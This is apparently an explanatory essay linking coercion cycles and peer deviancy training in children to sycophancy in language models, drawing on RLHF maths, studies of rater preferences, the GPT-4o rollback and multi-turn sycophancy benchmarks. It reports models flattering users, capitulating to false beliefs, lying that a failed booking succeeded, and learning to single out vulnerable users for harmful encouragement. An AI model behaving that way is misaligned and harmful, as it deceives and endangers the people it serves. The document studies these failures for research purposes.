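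*A Learning Theory Approach to Attachment Theory* suggests that a parent who is losing a struggle with a screaming child can feel incompetent or unloved, and that giving in, besides ending the noise, relieves this feeling and makes the child affectionate again. For some children who feel unnoticed, even angry attention can be rewarding, so a scolding may strengthen the behaviour it was meant to stop. Parents often give in with irritation and criticism, which can leave the child feeling rejected even though he got what he wanted.

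The cycle can start without bad parenting. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on early conduct problems, describes how irritable, hard-to-soothe babies can wear their parents down, making them less warm, harsher and less consistent. In the theories it covers, coercive cycles persist as the child grows and eventually spread to the child's relationships with teachers and other children.

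In an early study, *Reciprocity and coercion*, Patterson and Reid (1970) tried to distinguish coercion from ordinary give and take. They expected any two family members to treat each other about equally well or badly, and their observations supported this. The exceptions tended to involve parents or children whose behaviour was deviant. In those pairs, one member coerced the other. The coercer tended to get a positive reward, while the person who complied got relief. This matches the story of the tablet, but observing that a consequence follows a behaviour doesn't show that it strengthens the behaviour.

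Mitnick's group ran a more recent test with teenage couples instead of parents and children. They recruited 209 couples aged 14 to 18 in and around New York City. During a three-hour visit, each couple spent 20 minutes discussing their real disagreements. The couples also did tasks designed to cause friction, such as building a Lego model against the clock, each with one arm behind their back. Coders classified each person's behaviour in five-second intervals.

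The main measure, taken from the discussions, was how readily one partner stopped being hostile just after the other had turned hostile, compared with moments when the other hadn't. The researchers treated this retreat as negative reinforcement for escalating. Patterson's theory originally emphasised the end of the conflict as the reinforcer, but many of the couples never reached that point.

Teenagers whose partners tended to retreat in this way had been somewhat more aggressive towards them in the past year, according to questionnaires both partners filled in. The correlations with psychological aggression (0.13) and physical aggression (0.16) were statistically significant, but they correspond to only about 2% of the variation in aggression, and the explained variation was not itself significant. Answering hostility with hostility had no detectable relationship with aggression, which gives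 some support to coercion theory because simple retaliation would not explain the pattern. Partners' scores were also correlated with each other (0.30), as they would be if each were training the other to escalate.

The study can't show that backing down caused the aggression. The couples came in only once, and those with a history of violence may already have learned to back down quickly out of fear. The measure also misses some of the clearest cases of giving in. It counts a retreat only when a hostile partner stops being hostile, so it excludes a girl who calmly says "fine, we'll do it your way." Mitnick and colleagues also didn't test whether a retreat made the next escalation more likely, which it would have to do to be a reinforcer.

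Parent training tries to break the cycle by changing what the parent does. *A Parenting Behavior Intervention (the Strengthening Families Program) for Families* describes a course that teaches parents to praise and pay attention to behaviour they want and ignore behaviour they don't, using methods adapted partly from Patterson's work. The mother in the example would hold firm about the tablet while the boy screams, and praise him on the evenings when he puts it away. The screaming may get worse before it fades, as behaviour often does during extinction. If she gives in after ten minutes, she rewards a longer and louder tantrum than before.

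Controlled trials have generally found that parent training reduces children's conduct problems. This is better evidence than the correlations in teenage couples, because the researchers changed something and measured the result. But the courses teach several things at once. The Strengthening Families Program also includes problem-solving and relationship counselling, so an improvement wouldn't show that withholding the reward for screaming caused it. Patterson and Reid thought that long-term improvement would be more likely if treatment also made family members more reciprocal with each other. In the example, the boy would need a pleasant way to get more tablet time, such as asking for it before his mother tells him to stop.

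### Friends who laugh at the same stories

Coercion is unpleasant for both sides, so both have some reason to want it to end. But friends enjoy deviancy training, in which they reward each other for talking about breaking rules. Thomas Dishion, a psychologist who worked with Patterson, gave an example in a National Academies publication. A child talks about something deviant and a friend laughs. The child then makes the story more extreme, and the friend encourages that too. The two may take turns as storyteller and audience, so the positive reinforcement runs both ways.

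Dishion, Spracklen and colleagues (1996), in *Deviancy training in male adolescent friendships*, videotaped 186 boys aged 13 and 14 talking with their friends. Coders recorded whether the boys talked about breaking rules or ordinary topics, and whether the listener laughed or paused. Pairs who responded more positively to talk about breaking rules also talked about it more. In pairs where both boys had been arrested, rule-breaking talk and laughter reliably followed one another. The pattern was different in pairs where only one boy or neither had been arrested.

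Listeners may influence a conversation as much by what they ignore as by what they laugh at. Dishion (2004) reports that antisocial boys responded more positively to deviant talk and did not reinforce normal talk. If a boy's friend laughs at a story about shoplifting and ignores one about football, even occasional laughter makes shoplifting the better topic. If the friend also enjoyed the football story, the same amount of laughter would give the boy less reason to talk about shoplifting.

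McDowell and Caron (2010), in *Matching in an Undisturbed Natural Human Environment*, tested this idea with the matching equation. They analysed 20-minute conversations between 210 boys at risk of delinquency and their friends. They counted any mention of violating a law or convention, such as lying to parents, as rule-breaking talk, and counted an approving remark or a smile as a reinforcer if it came directly after the other boy spoke. The version of the equation with adjustable sensitivity and bias described the boys' talk accurately, but the original, stricter version did not.

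A good fit may be weak evidence of what the boys had learned. Simon and Baum's objection about guaranteed fits applies if a friend responded positively to about the same share of both kinds of talk. They add that 20-minute conversations may be too short to avoid a forced fit even if the shares differed. Dishion's finding that antisocial boys didn't reinforce normal talk is some evidence that the shares did differ in the pairs that matter most, but it doesn't answer the objection about length.

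Simon and Baum also point out that nobody controlled the friends' reactions, so the direction of cause is unknown. A boy may talk more about stealing because his friend smiles at it, or the friend may smile more because he hears more stories about it. The two may also have become friends because they both already liked such stories. Researchers could test this by asking one boy in each pair to smile only at ordinary stories and seeing whether his friend started telling more of them. The Oregon Youth Study data that McDowell and Caron analysed included no such test.

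Studies that follow people over time can at least show which came first. *Peer deviancy training and peer coercion* (2008) followed 267 children from kindergarten to third or fourth grade, and found that the two processes were distinct and that both predicted later conduct problems. van de Bongardt, Reitz and colleagues (2016), in *Observed Normativity and Deviance in Friendship Dyads' Conversations About Sex*, describe an earlier study of 206 young men who spent five minutes talking with a male friend about girls they knew. Hostile talk was related to later aggression towards a female partner. The conversation itself is unlikely to have caused much of that aggression. It more likely reflected how the friends usually talked, or attitudes the young men already held.

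Van de Bongardt and colleagues studied 61 pairs of Dutch friends and looked for influence in both directions. How one friend talked about sex was related to what the other believed their peers did and approved of. Friends may therefore teach each other what is normal as well as reward each other's stories. If so, the effect could continue after the rewards stop, because a boy who thinks everybody shoplifts doesn't need a friend's approval each time.

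The most direct way to stop deviancy training would be to remove the friends who laugh at a boy's rule-breaking talk. The arrest records fit this idea, since the exchange of such talk and laughter was characteristic of pairs in which both boys had been arrested. But boys who choose law-abiding friends may already differ from other boys, so this is weak evidence that changing a boy's friends would change his behavior.

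Group therapy could give delinquent teenagers new peers who reinforce their misconduct. Bahr Weiss and colleagues doubt that this does much harm, because the group may add only a little to the reinforcement that the teenagers already get from peers in their neighbourhoods and classrooms. By the same argument, a therapist who stops the group from rewarding misconduct with laughter for an hour a week may help only a little, because the teenagers' usual peers would still reinforce it the rest of the time.

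## How users' ratings train a model to agree

A user's thumbs-up is pooled with others in training and slightly changes how the model answers everybody, whereas a boy who laughs at his friend's story about shoplifting rewards only that friend. Most raters may like agreement only a little better than criticism, but the trained model can still end up agreeing almost every time. Training keeps shifting the model towards whichever answers score higher, even after the model agrees as often as the raters would have chosen.

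### From a slight preference to a large change

Developers often build reward models on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Turned around, the formula gives the gap in scores that would explain a known preference:

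r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose people ask a model about their business plans, and every answer either agrees that the plan is sound or points out a problem. Raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the old policy, because a model that pursues the score without limit can drift into strange text that scores well only through the reward model's mistakes. Training tries to maximise

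average reward − β × KL(new policy, old policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones, and β sets the price of that difference. The policy that does best has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

With only two kinds of answer, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(gap/β), which here is 1.5^(1/β). If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, its odds were 0.25. At β = 1, they rise to 0.375, and the model agrees about 27% of the time. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 57.7, so the odds rise to about 14.4 and the model agrees about 94% of the time.

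The table repeats the calculation for other preferences. Each cell gives the share of agreeing answers after training, starting from 20%.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 56% | 24% | 29% | 74% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 14% | 10% | 0.4% |

The bottom row shows that the mathematics does not inherently favor flattery. If raters slightly prefer criticism, the same training nearly eliminates agreement. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 37% in the top right cell, and a model that never agreed would stay at zero, because multiplying zero gives zero.

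The example assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all critical answers another, that the reward model has learned the raters' choices exactly, and that training reaches the best possible policy. It also ignores everything else raters care about, such as accuracy and length. The 94% figure therefore shows how much training can amplify a 60% preference when nothing counteracts it, and isn't a forecast for any real assistant.

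Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If answers that agree with the user always score higher, even slightly, the chosen answer will agree whenever at least one of the N does. For example, if 20% of the language model's answers agree with the user, the best of eight will agree 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Researchers often use best-of-N as a quick check of which kinds of answer a reward model scores highly.

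### What raters' choices contain

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether real raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. They used 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels, and it was right about 71% of the time on comparisons it hadn't seen.

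No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. Even a six-point effect corresponds to the 56% row of the table, where strong training pressure raises agreement from 20% to 74%.

The same study found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. These models are out of date, but the study's results on training are still useful because they were mixed. The researchers used Claude 2's reward model in two ways. Under best-of-N sampling, the chosen answers became less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. During reinforcement learning,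 the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes. The reward model was the same, so its preferences alone can't explain the different results. The starting model, the prompts and the training method all differed.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were judging answers about someone else's misconception, whereas users who click thumbs-up are often judging answers about their own.

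### When training amplifies agreement

Real answers vary more than the two kinds with fixed scores in the simple example, so that example can't settle when training will increase sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general condition. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training described above.) On a given prompt, training makes the model agree more if and only if the average of e^(reward/β) is higher among the old model's agreeing answers than among its correcting answers. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the β used here.)

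When β is large, training barely changes the model, and whether agreement rises depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score. With a small β, the exponential gives the few best answers so much weight that they can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 19 out of 20 corrections score 0 and the twentieth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.25. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, light training at β = 10 raises that to 21%. Heavier training at β = 1 cuts it to below 8%, because the model learns to write the high-scoring correction. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering answers could make agreement more common even if raters prefer the typical correction.

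The size of the change also depends on how consistently the old model responded to a false belief. If it almost always corrected the belief, or almost always endorsed it, training changes its behavior little. Preference training can therefore amplify sycophancy but can't create it in a model that shows none.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct, and three public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, in which a different language model wrote N answers and the highest-scoring one was kept. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with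 the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The successful prediction is the strongest part of this evidence. The 30% to 40% figure means that correction scored higher on most prompts. The figure also deserves more caution, because the agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user. Those answers may have been warmer in tone, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that warmth. The reward models were also small by commercial standards.

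Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that bias towards agreement should be worst when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer the answer that shares it. Unlike a paid rater reading a stranger's question, a user with a thumbs-up button both receives the agreement and rewards it, which is much closer to the situation of the pairs in the human experiments. If the conjecture is right, replacing paid raters with users' clicks would make training reward flattery more, even if the users were just as careful.

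### Singling out the users who reward harm

A model that trains on its own users' reactions can also learn who they are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones before starting the next round.

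They set up four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to lie that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
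- Users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the dangers. In this set-up, users who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The model already tended to agree and learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one version of the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% preferred sensible advice. The model learned to identify the 2% from users' background descriptions and gave harmful answers only to them.

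A minority this small can have this effect because its ratings don't compete with everyone else's. In Skinner's terms, a description of a dependent, trusting user became the situation in which encouragement was rewarded. The other 98% of users lacked that description, so their ratings seldom penalized the model's responses to it. An average over all users would hide the problem for the same reason. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than it had before training.

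When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Reading the reasoning is therefore a poor way to detect harmful advice, though the reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answers.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers made some of them vulnerable, usually by describing them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target these users without that label, as long as something else in their descriptions set them apart. Real users may give less consistent ratings, which would make them harder to target, but they also reveal far more about themselves than a one-paragraph profile does. Williams and colleagues point out that using paid raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who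 will judge its answer.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company training a model on users' ratings and making it more sycophantic. The rollout finished on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

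Besides adding the thumbs-up signal, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an agreeing answer scores 0.3 lower than a critical one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the agreeing answer scores 0.14 lower overall. At β = 0.1, a model that agrees 20% of the time before training then agrees about 6% of the time after it. If the two signals have equal weight, the agreeing answer scores 0.10 higher overall, and the model ends up agreeing about 40% of the time. Users prefer agreement equally strongly in both cases, and only the weights chosen by the developers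 differ.

OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it.

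The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model that has become too good at pleasing people should score very well on all of these measures. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the same criticism applies to the test.

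OpenAI's account is believable partly because it is embarrassing, and companies rarely publish this much about their own failures. It supports the claim that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy. It doesn't show how much they contributed, because it is an early assessment of several changes made at once and includes no comparison with a version trained without those ratings.

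### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study of raters' preferences, later helped lead a study of what users reward in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what it calls disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. A language model classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them.

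Severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. The most common route to false beliefs was sycophantic validation. In some conversations, a user proposed a speculative theory, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user returned with a more elaborate version. Most conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs escalated.

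The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types.

Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the advice had led the user to make a judgement or take an action that wasn't really their own. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

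The reward used in training usually arrives while the user is still pleased, and the regret may come days later in a conversation that nobody rates. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same criticism of preference labels in general, which reward whatever feels supportive at the end of a single session. The user may complain too late to affect the original rating, or may never discover the mistake.

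These ratings don't prove that people liked being misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the user may have valued the sympathy or the practical help in it. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from most users, and they tend to leave them when an answer is strikingly good or bad.

Another experiment suggests that users' ratings don't always carry over into training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. A reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then chose the best. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. The reward model therefore largely lacked the bias toward disempowering answers found in users' ratings, but it did little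 to correct the problem either. The prompts were artificial, so the result is evidence about how one reward model scores answers, not about how often Claude misleads people.

### Where the agreement comes from in the first place

If preference training only amplifies a model's existing tendency to agree, that tendency must come from earlier training. In pretraining, the first stage, models learn from text full of people deferring to each other. They then imitate example answers in instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), and those answers may be obliging too. In Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study, Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

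*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models, whose developers had published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage. It used SycEval, ELEPHANT and a set of opinion questions on which the user has already taken a side. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores in percent. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the final column gives scores from after an extra round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

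| Test | Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (drops a correct answer) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion questions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
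| ELEPHANT (personal advice) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Instruction tuning raised scores far more on opinions and personal advice, with advice scores rising by 27 to 35 points. The largest single increase after instruction tuning came when OLMo 3 was trained on tasks with checkable answers, which raised its score on opinion questions from 81.8 to 93.5. Raters' preference for agreement does not directly explain that increase.

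This is a serious problem for the simple explanation that users' approval makes models sycophantic, though percentage points understate some of the effect. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinion questions doubles its odds of agreeing, from about 5.6 to 11.5. In the business-plan example, the same multiplier would take a model from 20% agreement to about 34%. But the other five cases still don't support this explanation, because the score fell or stayed the same.

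Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside each model that is associated with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. The datasets that triggered it most strongly all came from instruction tuning, which also used much more data than preference training. This fits the test scores but doesn't prove that those datasets caused the sycophancy, because nobody retrained the models without them.

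All three families used published preference data, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when a company adds clicks from its own users, as OpenAI did. Those results and OpenAI's account can both be right.

Different forms of sycophancy also have different origins, which adds to the confusion. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. Sometimes they put a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model that had only been through pretraining moved towards the claim, and moved further when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Other times they objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or an alternative. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later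 checkpoint gave way more often.

They also separated how far a user's claim moves a model from the model's initial confidence. A model that starts out very confident in an answer may keep it even when the claim shifts its probabilities a lot. Counting changed answers therefore combines the two, and later training affects both. When an objection named another answer, most of the trained models were about as likely to drop a high-confidence answer as a low-confidence one, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

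The two studies seem to disagree about pretrained models, but their tests differ. In Yang's table, these models drop correct answers at high rates on SycEval, whereas Yao's mostly keep theirs. SycEval uses rebuttals that escalate to fake justifications and citations, and has another model judge free-form answers. Yao's group used a bare objection and read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. A pretrained model may continue a persuasive false argument because that's how such a text would go on.

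Capitulation is the behaviour that most resembles the coercion cycle, in which a parent learns to give in because the child then stops screaming. But capitulation can appear without reinforcement. Two of the model families that Yao and colleagues tested had separate checkpoints from the end of instruction tuning, when the models had only imitated examples and no rater had yet rewarded them for giving in. Those models already gave in more than their pretrained versions did. Reinforcement may still strengthen capitulation later, and one of the studies that Yao and colleagues review found that it grew mainly during preference training.

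*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of OLMo-2 in which answers suggested in the prompt began to influence the model within the first few billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining, long before anyone rated an answer.

System prompts can change how sycophantic a model is without any training. Shapira's group got the same language model to endorse a user's mistake or correct it just by changing its instructions, and OpenAI's Sunday night edit to its system prompt reduced much of the harm before the company restored the old model. Neither case shows how much of an ordinary assistant's agreeableness comes from its instructions. But because instructions alone can have this effect, a user who notices an assistant becoming more flattering overnight can't tell whether ratings contributed.

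## How a model adapts to one user through conversation and memory

A user's messages, like a developer's instructions, can make a model more flattering without any training. Each time the user writes, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model bases its next answer on all of it. If p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x in an empty chat, the probability after a conversation c is p(y | x, c). The weights are the same in both cases, but the answers can differ a lot. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) calls this difference a belief shift and includes cases where nobody is trying to persuade the model, such as when it reads documents for a task.

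Suppose the man with the sock business asks whether to lease a warehouse, in the same conversation where the assistant praised his courage. The model reads his question after several pages in which both of them treated the business as a good idea. In a new chat, the same model might first ask how many socks he has sold.

An assistant with memory carries some of this into new chats. A program typically extracts facts about the user from old conversations and adds them to the prompt as a short profile. The man's profile might read "leaving his job to launch a subscription business, likes encouragement". If he asks the assistant to try again and keeps the warmer version, that version also stays in the conversation and can influence later answers.

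### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a user's history matters, using conversations collected from 38 students at 11 US colleges. For two weeks, each student asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, ranging from 14 to 277.

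The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context, and the change in percentage points when the model also had a student's conversation or a memory profile distilled from it.

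| Model | No context | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it summarised. The prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for part of the increase. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are less reliable because it responded to some long conversations with gibberish, and the researchers dropped 38% of them.

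The extra agreement doesn't seem to come from the model knowing the student well. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini also described each student's personality, and how accurate the student found the description made no significant difference to how sycophantic the advice was. Unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

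Knowledge of the user mattered more for what the study calls perspective sycophancy, slanting an explanation towards the user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on topics such as abortion and taxes, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their politics, on a scale from 1 to 4. They rated the two versions differently 48% of the time, but the conversation didn't significantly raise either model's average rating. However, ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the student called the model's guess about their politics very accurate than when the model declined to guess.

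The sample was small, and all the conversations were with one model. The researchers compared a full history with none, so they couldn't tell whether agreement grew from day to day. Since the students never replied to the advice on the dilemmas, the researchers measured only the user's influence on the model.

### What a profile adds

Some of the extra agreement could be warranted if a profile contains relevant information. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised this inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

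A profile of somebody else had little effect, and a long run of unrelated maths and science questions lowered the rate by 1.5 points. This drop conflicts with the two-week study, in which unrelated text made three models more agreeable. The newer study covered more models and scored agreement more carefully, so length alone probably isn't a general cause of sycophancy. When the unrelated questions came between the profile and the message, the profile added 3.9 points instead of 7.

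Memory systems may also lose information when they summarise conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three such systems with five models and found more sycophancy than when the models read the old chats. The step that extracts memories substantially increased sycophancy. One possible reason is that a note such as "believes the margins will hold up" keeps the user's opinion but drops the assistant's objections. *PersistBench* (2026) also found high rates of memory-induced sycophancy in both frontier and open models.

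Personalisation can increase one kind of agreement while reducing another. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that six of nine models gave significantly more emotional validation when they personalised answers to open-ended requests for advice. But the personalised answers accepted the user's framing of the problem less often.

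### Giving in over many turns

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a simulated user who, unlike the students in the two-week study, was only trying to change the model's answer. It used 100 questions with a false factual premise, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 that took a stereotype for granted. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, who was wrong, confident and impossible to persuade. After each reply, it chose one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. A run ended after 25 turns or when the tested model collapsed, meaning that it stated the user's false belief as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of runs that had ended in collapse after 5 and 25 turns.

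| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The false-premise figures include two to eight questions per model where the first answer was already wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though its verdicts matched a human's on 88% of a sample.

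The total number of runs in which a model has given in can rise even if its resistance doesn't weaken, because each added turn is another chance to give in. Among the false-premise runs in which GPT-5.6 Terra had not given in after five turns, it gave in during the next five in 27%. Among those in which it had not given in after 20 turns, it gave in during the last five in only 17%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 34% and 7%. The models may have given in early on the questions where their confidence was lowest, so the remaining runs were the ones where they were least likely to give in.

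The type of pressure also seems to matter. The model's position weakened in 44% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, compared with 20% to 26% for other tactics. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns on 50% of false premises when the challenges responded to its replies, and on 20% when they followed a fixed script.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, used conversations that were shorter and more ordinary than a 25-turn argument about traffic lights. Each had five messages from a simulated user and five replies. For example, the user might want a complaint letter that accuses a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, and keep pressing when the assistant says there is no evidence of that. The assistant could change its position in response to new evidence or express sympathy without being counted as failing.

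Even so, failure rates in the 390 conversations designed to test sycophancy ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6-Astra failed 27.4% of the time. The most common failure was dropping a supported position under pressure alone, and 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios in which one model had already failed.

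Real conversations show a similar pattern at lower rates. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the rest.

Models also follow an objection more often than the same opinion stated in advance. Yao and colleagues gave trained models the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. When the sentence came with the question, the models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. When it came as a reply to their answer, they followed it 61% to 100% of the time.

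### Where the coercion cycle fits

In the coercion cycle, a parent gives in to end a child's screaming, which teaches the child to scream and the parent to give in. Similarly, suppose an assistant keeps mentioning the margins to the man with the socks. He writes, "You're being really negative." The assistant replies that he knows his customers best, and he stops complaining.

The man's behavior in this exchange fits the cycle. Complaining got rid of the criticism (negative reinforcement) and brought him praise (positive reinforcement). If these consequences reinforce his complaining, he will complain sooner the next time an assistant raises a problem. Anthropic's figures suggest that pushback often gets this result, though they don't show whether the pushback came before the sycophancy or whether those users later objected more.

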